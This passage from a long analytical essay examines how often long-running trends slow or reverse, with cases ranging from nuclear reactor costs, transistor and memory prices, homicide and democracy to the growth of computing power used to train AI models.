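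Overnight costs are still a reasonable measure of whether the building work itself became more expensive, but a poor measure of whether nuclear power became more expensive for its buyers. For both kinds of cost, the American rise is well established, and the French one is probably real but smaller than Grubler first thought. The evidence for other countries doesn't support a general law that reactors become more expensive as people build more of them.

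### The price of a transistor

From the mid-1960s, chipmakers regularly shrank the smallest features on a chip by about 30 per cent. Each shrink roughly halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so twice as many fitted on a silicon wafer. The cost of processing a wafer usually rose too, but by much less than 100 per cent. While this continued, the cost of making a transistor fell by 20 to 30 per cent a year.

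The cost per transistor stopped falling around 2012, when the "28-nanometre" generation of chips went into mass production, according to an analysis by Milind Shah of Google reported in Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*. Until then, each new generation had cut the cost by about 30 per cent. Five more generations at that rate would have cut it by 83 per cent. Instead, transistors on 5- and 3-nanometre chips cost slightly more than those on 28-nanometre chips, according to PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago*.

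There was some warning that chip costs would stop falling. Slides by the economist Kenneth Flamm include a price index for chips that foundries make for other companies. Quality-adjusted prices fell by 16 per cent in 2005 but by only 8 per cent in 2010. The underlying problem was that features had become too small to print in one pass with the light chipmakers were using, so they had to print the finest layers several times. The extra steps used up the savings from packing more transistors onto each wafer.

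Foundries keep their costs secret, which weakens the evidence. A conference report on the website of Cadence, a chip-design software company, traced the early charts of rising transistor costs to a single consultancy's model, and Intel said at the time that its costs were still falling on schedule. Shah's analysis and the chip designers Flamm cites broadly agree with that model, so costs probably did stop falling, but the slight rise since 2012 could easily be an error in the estimates.

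The cost per transistor has stopped falling, but it isn't clear that it has started to rise. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing after that, so Moore's original law held for longer. The random walk model could not have predicted the stall, because it allows random shocks to the cost but assumes a constant drift, and here the drift changed.

### Memory chips

Memory prices have risen much faster than transistor or nuclear costs ever did. In October 2026, a basic memory chip for PCs cost $27.50, more than twice as much as the same chip a year earlier and a record for the nineteenth month in a row (Rojas, 2026, *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*). The reason is also different, because the three companies that make nearly all of the world's advanced memory now give priority to customers building AI data centres.

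The average price of DRAM, the main working memory in computers, has risen even more. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites figures from the research firm Counterpoint showing that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 per cent higher than a year earlier, while shipments grew about 4 per cent. This implies that the average price rose to about 4.5 times its earlier level. Some of that increase probably comes from a shift towards more expensive kinds of memory, so the price of any one chip may have risen less.

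In Farmer and Lafond's 37 years of data, the price of DRAM fell by an average of 36 per cent a year, with a *K* of 0.38. Under their model, a doubling in one year is three standard deviations above that trend and should happen about once in 700 years. The 4.5-fold rise is five standard deviations above it. Farmer and Lafond found little sign of such extreme shocks in their forecast errors, but this rise suggests that their model underestimates the probability of large price jumps.

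If the shock is permanent, as in a random walk, the price of DRAM will start falling again from its present level, and at 36 per cent a year it would take more than three years to undo a 4.5-fold rise. If the rise comes only from a shortage, high profits should pay for new factories, and the price could drop back towards the old trend much sooner. A return towards the old trend is more plausible in the long run, because nothing has made memory harder to manufacture.

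DRAM prices may still take a while to start falling again. The research firm TrendForce expects them to rise by another 10 to 15 per cent in the last quarter of 2026, then by smaller amounts in each quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). The quarterly forecasts for 2027 add up to a rise of 8 to 31 per cent over the year. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027, and neither firm forecasts a fall that year.

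The demand behind the shortage is very large. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory makes up 47 per cent of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and will make up 68 per cent in 2027, when their total capital spending grows by half. If so, their spending on memory would more than double, while their capital spending on everything else would fall by about 9 per cent. Buyers with less money are already holding back. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that makers of consumer electronics are struggling to absorb the cost.

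The records cover nineteen months, far short of the ten years needed for a reversal. But anyone forecasting what a computer will cost in 2027 can't ignore a rise of this size just because it will probably end.

### Batteries and solar panels

Battery prices have risen twice since the research firm BloombergNEF began tracking them in 2010. They rose in 2022, then fell in each of the next three years. In 2026, the average price of a battery pack rose 5 per cent to $117 per kilowatt-hour, as Kothari reports in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up*.

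The rise is small compared with the fall before it. EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) reports that packs still cost 92 per cent less than in 2010 after inflation, an average fall of about 15 per cent a year. Had that rate continued in 2026, packs would have cost about $95 per kilowatt-hour. The difference between $95 and $117 equals about sixteen months of decline at that rate.

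The global average combines different regional changes. Prices rose by 16 per cent in North America, mostly because of tariffs and more local production, but by only 2 per cent in China. They fell by 4 per cent in Europe, where buyers had better access to cheap Chinese batteries. A tariff can keep prices high for as long as a government wants, but those high prices don't mean that manufacturers have become worse at making batteries.

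Prices rose most for batteries that store electricity on the grid and in data centres, by 23 per cent to $89, because demand grew so quickly. The year before, the price of these batteries had fallen by 45 per cent to $70, which BloombergNEF attributes to intense competition among Chinese manufacturers with too much capacity. Even after the increase, they cost about 30 per cent less than in 2024. Some of the 2026 rise was therefore a recovery from an unusually low price.

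Raw materials also contributed. Lithium cost more than twice as much at the start of 2026 as a year earlier, although it was still about 70 per cent below its 2022 peak, according to the IEA. Evelina Stoikou, BloombergNEF's head of battery supply chain research, says that battery prices peaked in early 2026 and are now falling, and she expects the long decline to continue more slowly. That conclusion may be premature for storage batteries. *CATL, EVE Energy lead Chinese manufacturers' battery storage cell price hikes* (Xiao, 2026) describes a new wave of price increases by major Chinese makers in September.

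The decline in solar module prices had a longer interruption in the 2000s, when purified silicon was scarce and prices stayed well above their trend. Manufacturers built more silicon plants, and the decline resumed. The price changes of 2026 look minor by comparison. European module prices rose in October after two months of falls (Touriño Jacobo, *European solar module and inverter prices rose in October*, 2026). Production costs in China rose in the third quarter, but weak demand kept manufacturers from passing on the full increase (Shanghai Metals Market, *Costs Rise, Buyers Resist*, 2026). By November, Chinese export prices were slipping again as manufacturers cleared old stock (*China's TOPCon solar module export prices slip*, 2026).

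A forecaster who sees a price rise should find out whether the product has become harder to make, because that makes the increase more likely to last. A shortage of silicon or memory gives companies a reason to produce more, and the added supply ends the shortage. When nuclear reactors became more complicated, the higher costs put buyers off, so builders had fewer chances to repeat a design and get better at it.

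### The airspeed record

Some trends in performance end because nobody wants to pay for the next improvement. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engines, beginning with propellers and then turbojets. Engineers improved each type until it neared its limit, and then a better type replaced it. Kurzweil expects technology in general to follow this pattern, but the airspeed record has stood at about 3,500 kilometres an hour since an American SR-71 spy plane set it in 1976.

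Engineers could have built faster aircraft. In 1967 the X-15, an experimental rocket plane, reached more than 7,200 kilometres an hour, though it did not qualify for the speed record because a larger aircraft had carried it aloft. But a faster jet would have needed a new kind of engine and materials that could survive the heat, and by then satellites and missiles could do much of the work that might have justified the expense.

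An engineer who studied only the engines would have known roughly where the last type would reach its limit. Predicting that no new type would replace it required judging budgets and military needs. Earlier switches from one engine type to the next were a poor guide to whether another would follow, because governments had paid for them during wars and an arms race.

A record can stop rising but can't fall, so it also doesn't show when the technology available to people gets worse. Concorde carried passengers at about twice the speed of sound until 2003, and airliners since then have flown at less than half that speed.

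## How often long trends reverse and what came first

Nobody has compiled a complete list of long trends. Anyone who tried would have to settle thousands of questions about what to measure, such as whether to follow the airspeed record or the fastest flight that passengers can buy. Any reversal rate therefore depends on which trends were counted.

These are the main cases so far:

| Case | Length of trend before the break | Kind of break | How long it lasted | Undone? |
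|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling homicide, western Europe | 120 to 400 years | Reversal | About 30 years | Partly, after 1992 |
| Rising literacy, England | About 200 years | Slowdown (a stall) | 80 to 100 years | Yes, by 1913 |
| Signatures in Lancashire | About 200 years | Reversal in writing, probably an artefact for reading | About 50 years | Yes |
| First spread of democracy | About 100 years | Reversal | 20 years | Yes, by 1962 |
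| Third wave of democracy | 29 to 38 years | Reversal | 13 to 22 years so far | No |
| Accelerating world population | At least 250 years | Slowdown (the growth rate itself reversed) | Over 50 years so far | No |
| Fewer large wars after 1945 | About 60 years | Possibly a chance run | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Falling reactor costs, United States | Just over 10 years | Reversal | About 50 years so far | No |
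| Falling cost per transistor | Nearly 50 years | Slowdown (a stall) | About 14 years so far | No |
| Rising airspeed record | About 70 years | Slowdown (a stall) | 50 years so far | No |

Only the trend in homicide and the first spread of democracy clearly reversed after lasting about a century. Both resumed their old direction within a few decades, and English literacy also recovered. Most of the breaks that haven't ended are recent and have had less time to end, so these recoveries are only weak evidence that long social trends usually resume.

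### Long trends that have not reversed

The share of children who die before the age of five has fallen by 60 per cent worldwide since 1990, according to UNICEF's *2025 Child Mortality Report Key facts* (2026). The decline continues, but WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) reports that its pace has dropped by more than 60 per cent since 2015. By UNICEF's figures, the annual decline slowed from 3.9 per cent to 1.5. Mortality would halve in about 18 years at the old pace and in about 46 at the new one.

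A forecaster who extended the pre-2015 pace of decline would have expected under-five mortality to fall by 30 per cent between 2015 and 2024, but it fell by about 13 per cent. About 4.9 million children under five died in 2024. UN IGME's *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026) also reports that progress is stalling in some places, so a few countries could be close to a reversal even though the world as a whole is not.

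The highest national life expectancy has been rising since about 1840. That figure combines the death rates of people of all ages in a single year. Demographers can instead measure the average lifespan of everyone born in one year. In rich countries, people born in 1900 lived to 62 on average and those born in 1938 to about 80, according to the Max Planck Society's *Cohort life expectancy is no longer rising as quickly*.

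Life expectancy thus rose by nearly half a year for each later year of birth. If that pace had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 99 on average. ADA News' *Life expectancy gains may be slowing for current generations* reports on a study of 23 high-income countries, which used six forecasting methods and found that the gains had slowed by 37 to 52 per cent for people born after 1939. At those slower rates, people born in 1980 would live to between 89 and 92 on average.

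The main reason is that very few young children still die in these countries. If 10 per cent of babies die and everyone else lives to 75, preventing all the infant deaths adds 7.5 years to life expectancy. If only 0.5 per cent die, preventing those deaths adds less than five months. The slowdown is still partly a forecast, because people born in 1980 are only in their forties. The Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research (2025) calls such forecasts educated estimates, and a breakthrough against the diseases of old age would change them.

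The cost of light has been falling for even longer. An hour's wages buy thousands of times as much artificial light as they did in 1800, because gas lamps replaced candles, electric bulbs replaced gas, and LEDs replaced older bulbs. LEDs already turn a large share of their electricity into light, so future savings will depend more on the price of electricity. Crop yields are a weaker example, because yields of the main grains have risen strongly only since the middle of the twentieth century, and wheat yields in parts of western Europe have hardly grown since the 1990s.

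Two of these four trends have clearly slowed or probably will slow, and none has reversed. But this sample is also biased, because these trends are famous for continuing.

### Two larger samples

AI Impacts found a large, clear leap in 32 per cent of technology trends, but that figure is an upper limit. The yearly rate of such leaps depends on how one averages the group's results. The average trend had 0.001 a year, or one in 1,000 years. Pooling the years of all the trends gives a lower rate of about 0.0002 a year, or one in 5,000 years, because some series include thousands of years of poor early data.

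The choice of measure also had a large effect on how often leaps appeared. Of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, 13 contained a leap of at least ten years' progress, compared with two of the six that tracked how well a product did its job. The number of leaps also depended on the assumed shape of the trend. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships made eleven such leaps between 1637 and 1876 relative to a linear or exponential trend, but none relative to a curve whose growth rate kept rising.

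AI Impacts looked only for upward leaps, and many of its series are all-time records, which cannot get worse, so its data are of little use for studying reversals. They do show that trends often break upwards. For example, the doubling time of book production dropped from 104 years to 43 soon after the printing press was invented.

National output is a better sample because researchers included every country with a long enough record, not just dramatic cases. In *The great wars, the great crash, and steady state growth*, Ben-David and Papell (1995) looked for the largest break in more than a century of output for each of 16 countries. The break usually came with a world war, but in Australia, Canada and the United States it came with the start of the Great Depression.

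A follow-up, *Unit Roots, Postwar Slowdowns and Long-Run Growth* (Ben-David, Lumsdaine and Papell, 2001), allowed each country two breaks, which divided its record into three periods. Most records ran from 1870 to 1989. Income per head grew by an average of 1.3 per cent a year in the first period, 3.4 per cent in the second and 2.4 per cent in the third.

Eleven of the 32 breaks lowered the growth rate. Nine of those came between 1955 and 1975, when the fast growth that had followed earlier crises ended. Five of the nine came in the 1950s and 1960s, before the 1973 oil crisis that most people blame for the slowdown. Even after slowing, six of the nine countries grew on average about twice as fast as they had before their first break.

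None of the breaks started a long decline. Average growth was positive in all 48 periods, and the lowest was 0.65 per cent a year, in Australia from 1891 to 1927. However, the sample favours success, since all 16 countries were rich by the end. A slump of ten years or so could also be hidden inside a longer period of growth. The study can't show how often trends break, because its method gives every country exactly two breaks.

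### How a structural break test works

Suppose a researcher has a hundred years of figures and suspects that the trend changed in year 60. A structural break test fits one line to the first 60 years and another to the last 40, then measures how much smaller the errors are than with a single line. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the researcher counts the change as a break only if the improvement is larger than chance would normally produce.

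If nobody knows the date of a break in advance, the researcher tries every possible year and keeps the one that fits best, as Hjort did with war deaths. The improvement in fit then has to be larger to count as significant. *Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012) gives an example with seven coefficients that might have changed. The test statistic has to reach 26.7 to be significant at the 1 per cent level, compared with about 18.5 for a date chosen beforehand.

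These tests find breaks late because a line fitted to a few years is unreliable. Hansen recommends ignoring possible breaks in the first and last 15 per cent of the record. Under this rule, researchers have to wait about 18 years to test for a break in a century-long trend, and about 71 years for a break in a 400-year trend. They can shorten the wait by dropping old data, or by using a different test that compares the latest errors with those in earlier stretches of the same length.

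Noise also delays the detection of a change in trend. Suppose a quantity rises by 2 units a year on average, but random shocks typically push the yearly change 4 units above or below that. If the average rise drops to zero, the forecaster has to distinguish an average yearly change of 0 from one of 2. The standard error of an average of *n* yearly changes is 4/√*n*, so it takes 16 years for that gap to equal two standard errors. If the quantity instead starts to fall by 2 a year, the gap is 4 and four years are enough, so reversals can be detected much sooner than slowdowns.

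The tests can also find breaks that never happened. In Hansen's example, based on American GDP from 1960 to 2011, the usual calculation gave a probability of 0.008 that chance alone would produce such strong evidence of a break. A simulation better suited to small samples raised it to 0.106. The most likely date for the break was the end of 1980, but one method gave a range of 1979 to 1982 and another gave 1981 to 2011. Given this uncertainty, it is unsurprising that Kremer couldn't confirm in 1990 that population growth had changed course around 1970.

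### A rough rate of reversal

The list below is an illustration, not a random sample, and its dates are rounded. It shows how long each trend ran before it reversed, and how long before it first slowed or reversed. For trends without a break, the count runs to the latest figures, except for English literacy, where the count stops in 1913, when literacy had almost reached 100 per cent.

| Trend | Start | Years without a reversal | Years without a slowdown or reversal |
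|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide, western Europe | 1840 | 120, then reversed | 120, then reversed |
| Number of democracies | 1820s | 100, then reversed | 100, then reversed |
| Literacy, England | 1550 | 360 | 200, then slowed |
| World population | 1700 | 325 | 270, then slowed |
| Income per head, United States | 1820 | 200 | 200 |
| Highest national life expectancy | 1840 | 185 | 185 |
| Child mortality | 1900 | 125 | 115, then slowed |
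| Cost of light | 1800 | 225 | 225 |
| Crop yields | 1940 | 85 | 85 |
| Total | | 1,725 | 1,500 |

Two reversals in 1,725 years make 0.12 per trend per century. Five breaks of either kind in 1,500 years make 0.33. Small changes to the list move the reversal rate a long way:

| List | Reversals | Years observed | Reversals per trend per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine trends | 2 | 1,725 | 0.12 |
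| Only the two that reversed | 2 | 220 | 0.91 |
| Without the last four trends | 2 | 1,105 | 0.18 |
| Homicide counted separately for 14 countries | 15 | 3,285 | 0.46 |
| American income replaced by that of all 16 countries | 2 | 3,355 | 0.06 |

The highest rate is fifteen times the lowest. Counting countries separately adds little information, because homicide turned upward in all 14 countries at about the same time and the same wars hit most of the 16 economies. Even if the nine trends were a random sample, two reversals would be compatible with any rate from about 0.01 to 0.42.

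Most of these rates are also biased low. A trend usually had to last about a century to get on the list, so its first hundred years could hardly contain a reversal. If the count starts 100 years into each trend, only 840 years remain and the reversal rate doubles to 0.24 per century. But the spread of democracy had barely lasted 100 years when it reversed, and leaving it out brings the rate back to 0.12.

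This later start also allows a fair comparison with the Lindy rule, which gives a century-old trend a 9 per cent chance of breaking within ten years. Counted from age 100, the list gives a 6 to 8 per cent chance of a slowdown or reversal, with reversals making up only 1 to 2 percentage points. The two figures roughly match, since the rule's also includes speed-ups. This supports the rule only mildly, because a slightly different list would not have matched it.

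The finding that slowdowns are more common than reversals is better supported, because it also appears in samples collected for other purposes. Growth slowed after 11 of the 32 breaks in national income, and none led to a long decline. Most of the periods of fast growth that Pritchett and Summers listed also ended in slowdowns. A forecaster with a century-old trend and no other information might start with a chance per decade of 1 to 3 per cent for a reversal and 5 to 10 per cent for a slowdown.

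### What came before the breaks

The events before these breaks fall into four rough groups, and each has counterexamples:

| Sign | Before a break | Where the trend continued anyway |
|---|---|---|
| A driver near its ceiling | Few child deaths left to prevent in rich countries | Propeller engines reached their limit, and jets replaced them |
| Dependence on one driver | Cheaper transistors depended on shrinking their features | Democracy's third wave depended on Catholic countries until communism collapsed |
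| Changed incentives | Satellites and missiles made faster aircraft less useful | Literacy in Lancashire began to recover as factory jobs spread |
| An outside shock | World wars and the Depression changed the growth of national incomes | Homicide kept falling through the Depression |

The groups overlap, and assigning a case to one of them is easy once we know how it ended. The rise in homicide fits only if we count a change in young men's ideals as a change in incentives, which is a loose use of the term.

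A ceiling explains why a trend slows down but not why it reverses. When nearly everybody can read, literacy can't rise much further, but that doesn't make it fall. A reversal needs something that pushes the trend back. Democracy declines when leaders weaken courts and censor the press for their own benefit. Builders pushed nuclear costs back up by moving to larger and more complicated reactors. A forecaster who finds that whatever drives a trend is running out should expect a slowdown, and should look for a separate reason before predicting a reversal.

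Outside shocks are common, but their effects often fade. In the 16-country study, the countries whose incomes fell most sharply tended to grow fastest afterwards. French output dropped steeply during the First World War and then returned to its old path, so the test detected no break there. Even a major invention may leave a trend unchanged. AI Impacts found that American deaths from syphilis were already falling and did not drop unusually sharply when penicillin arrived.

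Hand-picked counterexamples can't show how often each sign is a false alarm, and that rate affects how well the sign predicts reversals. As a made-up example, suppose 10 of 100 trends will reverse, and a warning sign appears before eight of those 10. If the sign also appears in 40 per cent of the 90 trends that continue, that adds 36 false alarms. Only eight of the 44 trends with the sign, or 18 per cent, will reverse. Dependence on one driver probably appears in at least 40 per cent of trends that continue, since almost any successful technology depends heavily on something.

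### Statistical early warnings

The ecologist Marten Scheffer and others have proposed slower recovery from disturbances as a warning sign. Some systems, such as a clear lake, return to their usual state after a disturbance, but can collapse into a different state if conditions become bad enough. Recovery takes longer as the point of collapse approaches. A forecaster may be able to see this in the data without understanding what is wrong.

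Suppose a fraction *r* of any shock remains a year later. Half of a shock fades within one year if *r* is 0.5, but takes 6.6 years to fade if *r* is 0.9. As *r* rises, each year's figure resembles the previous one more closely, which statisticians call rising autocorrelation. The variance of the series also rises, because the remaining effects of old shocks add to those of new ones. It is proportional to 1/(1 − *r*²), so it roughly quadruples when *r* goes from 0.5 to 0.9.

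The method can work well under controlled conditions. In *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, a strict threshold detected up to 65 per cent of approaching collapses, with a false-alarm rate of about 10 per cent. A looser threshold gave earlier warnings but raised the false-alarm rate above 50 per cent. *Early warning signals of recovery in complex systems* simulated cod populations recovering from overfishing. When a signal had to appear in at least two consecutive years, the method detected up to 83 per cent of recoveries and gave false alarms for 7 per cent of the populations that didn't recover.

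*Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a review, finds that the theoretical case for these signals is strongest for shallow lakes, so real lakes should be a favourable test. In one experiment, researchers gradually added predatory fish to a lake in Wisconsin, and variance and autocorrelation rose before its ecosystem changed. But in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) tested the indicators on plankton records from nine lakes and found that most did no better than chance, even though they had chosen the data preparation that gave the best predictions for the lakes that changed.

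A high detection rate can be misleading when false alarms are also common. One version of a machine-learning model in the same study detected 92 per cent of the approaching transitions in monthly data, but it also raised an alarm for 80 per cent of the series with no transition coming. If 10 per cent of systems are about to change, an alarm from this model raises the probability of a transition only to 11 per cent. With the strict threshold from the population study, an alarm would raise it to about 42 per cent.

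One problem is that many abrupt changes aren't the tipping points the theory describes. O'Brien and colleagues classed only four of the lakes' plankton communities as having gone through one. Others changed because conditions around them changed suddenly, so there was no reason for recovery to slow down beforehand. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies the opposite problem, classes of systems that always give warning signals although no tipping point is coming.

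Testing the method on famous collapses makes it look better than it is. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated populations in an environment that never got worse. A few hundred died out by chance, and many of these showed rising variance and autocorrelation first. A population that dies out by chance must suffer a quick run of losses, which looks like slow recovery. A historian who studied only the populations that died out would conclude that the warnings had worked, even though each population was likely to recover when the warning appeared.

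The method is poorly suited to these century-long trends anyway. Boettiger and Hastings used stretches of 500 time points before each collapse, while a century of annual homicide rates has 100. The theory also describes a system that keeps returning to a stable level, but English literacy before 1750 was still rising. A forecaster could measure departures from the trend line instead, but a slightly wrong line produces long runs of errors in the same direction, which look just like slow recovery.

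## Forecasts of computing power for AI

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and most of the increase came from higher spending. For leading language models, it estimates growth of fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent range of four- to sixfold. Fivefold annual growth amounts to about a 10,000-fold increase in under six years.

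The cost of a leading training run has risen 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, while the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen 49 per cent a year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, so the two increases together account for roughly all of the growth in training compute, although the figures cover different years.

### Signs of a break since 2024

Sales of AI computing power have grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, well below the pace of 2023. It is harder to tell whether growth in training compute has slowed too, because the leading companies have mostly stopped publishing the numbers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports limited data on closed models after early 2025, so the figure "fivefold since 2020" mostly describes growth before then.

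Growth may have slowed since then, judging by the few later figures. The largest training run in Epoch AI's list, at about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. If the record had grown fivefold in a year, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ by July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷, only about twice as much as Grok 4, according to New York Times figures cited in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (Parekh, 2026). But two models from different companies, with estimates made by different people, aren't enough to establish a new growth rate.

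OpenAI had already reduced the computing power it used for pretraining once, when GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives a reason to think the reduction was temporary: even the richest companies have to wait for data centres. Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more computing power in pretraining than GPT-4.5 had.

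The record for training computation could stop rising even with no shortage of chips or money, if companies can build leading models without record-breaking training runs. The airspeed record stalled in a similar way. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with no more than 10²⁶ calculations, a fifth of Grok 4's total, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post that quotes Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). A reply to the post points out that this covers only "most" of the models, so the largest, such as Claude Mythos, could have used more.

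### What the growth is made of

The total computing power used in a training run depends on how many chips work at once, how fast each one is and how long the run lasts. The cost depends on both the number of chips and the length of the run. Epoch AI estimates that runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Dividing the 3.5-fold annual growth in cost by 1.4 leaves growth of 2.5-fold a year from buying or renting more hardware at once.

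| Driver | Growth per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips running at the same time | 2.5-fold | Just over half |
| Performance per dollar | 1.5-fold | About a quarter |
| Length of the run | 1.4-fold | About a fifth |

Of the sources of growth in training compute, longer training runs have the clearest end date. A run longer than about nine months makes little economic sense, because a company that started later could use better chips and methods. Epoch AI expects training runs for leading models to reach nine months around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. If nothing replaced this source of growth, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

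This closely resembles the historical cases in which a driver neared its ceiling, such as the fall in child deaths in rich countries. One difference is that a company can make up for a shorter training run by using more chips, whereas nothing could replace the gains from falling infant deaths once few were left to prevent.

Performance per dollar can probably keep rising, though not smoothly. It was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. The obvious warning sign of a reversal would be dependence on a single driver, such as falling transistor costs, but AI chips have kept improving even though those costs stopped falling. That counts against predicting an early end to the rise in performance per dollar, although nobody can say which improvement will come next.

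The leading AI companies have more chips partly because they have taken a larger share of the world's supply. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Its stock grew roughly fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025.

A company's computing power can't grow faster than the world's supply indefinitely. In a scenario from Epoch AI, the two largest users, OpenAI and Anthropic, start with a combined 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and their share grows by about a third each year. It would reach about 40 per cent after two and a half years and 80 per cent within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply. The five best-equipped companies probably had slightly less than half of the total at the end of 2025, so they could reach this limit sooner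 if all five keep expanding.

This ceiling is as firm as the 100 per cent limit on literacy, but it is uncertain when it will be reached. Growth in the world's supply may also be slower than the 2025 figure. If chip sales grow 2.5-fold each year, the stock of chips will eventually grow at that rate too.

### Electricity, chips and memory

Limits on electricity supply mostly delay new computing power. A gigawatt data centre, which draws about as much power as a million American homes, takes about two years to build. Epoch AI has argued that larger projects take longer to go from plan to product, and that this alone slows growth. Companies also prefer to see what one investment earns before they make the next.

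The research firm SemiAnalysis lowered its forecasts in November 2026, citing delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American capacity as one reason, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). By comparison, OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.9 gigawatts.

Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing power at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The current leader, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. At that pace, the record would reach 6 million by January 2028, but Meta's Hyperion, the larger site that Epoch AI mentions, should have only 3.7 million by then. Companies can also spread one training run over several sites, so the size of the largest site doesn't firmly limit training compute.

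China has plenty of electricity and still lags far behind, because it lacks chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the power of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, then worked out how many chips could be running there. They arrived at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. This is one of the largest AI data centres in China, and it has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. (The 1.5 million figure for Colossus 2 would make it 5 per cent.)

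The gap at this site is likely to widen. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, an increase of about 45 per cent a year.

Huawei makes fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and its chips are less capable. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's total output of computing power at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. American export controls restrict Huawei's access to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from almost threefold to ninefold.

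About 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The world record therefore depends mainly on American supply. The export controls on China resemble the outside shocks that broke some historical trends, but they have held back one country while the record kept rising elsewhere. A war or blockade that cut off Taiwan's chip factories would be a much closer match, because it would affect nearly everyone.

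Memory is scarce in America as well. Chuang (2026) argued this in July in *Compute is no longer the AI bottleneck. Memory is*, and memory prices have kept setting records since. Running finished models also takes chips, and demand for that appears to be growing much faster than supply, so training has to compete for hardware. The closest historical case is the temporary silicon shortage that kept solar prices high in the 2000s. A memory shortage could easily delay the compute trend by a year or two, but it is a poor reason to expect a permanent slowdown.

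### Investors' willingness to pay

Rising spending is the largest driver of growth in AI computing power, and the one that most clearly has to slow. Companies' capital spending on AI will approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output, and the biggest cloud companies have been increasing theirs by about 70 per cent a year.

Once the leading companies have no more chips to take over from others, fourfold annual growth in computing power will require total spending to grow about 2.7-fold a year, even if performance per dollar keeps rising by 49 per cent a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7.2 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, about a sixth of current world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

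Investors don't seem to have reached their limit yet. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced the project. In the largest deal, investors lent $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors charged 5.75 per cent on most of the debt and 8.5 per cent on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom didn't back. So they will take some risk on Anthropic alone, but most of the money depended on a guarantee from an older company, and Broadcom can't guarantee ever larger sums without becoming a risk itself.

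Revenue has also grown quickly enough to justify a lot of borrowing. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026.

By November, SemiAnalysis had lowered its forecast of spending on AI chips from $1.04 trillion to $758 billion for 2028 and from $1.53 trillion to $923 billion for 2030, according to TMTPost's *机构：将2028年全球AI加速器资本支出预期由1.04万亿美元下调至7580亿美元，降幅高达28%*. Its main reasons were slower growth in AI companies' revenue and tighter financing. But *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) attributes more of the cut to falling prices than to falling volumes, and TMTPost puts the reduction in chip shipments at only 17 per cent. If chips get cheaper, computing power will fall short of the earlier forecast by much less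 than spending does.

The historical parallel here is the airspeed record, where incentives changed. The parallel is weak so far because AI companies' customers are spending more every month, but it would become much stronger if revenue growth stalled.

### A discount for 2030

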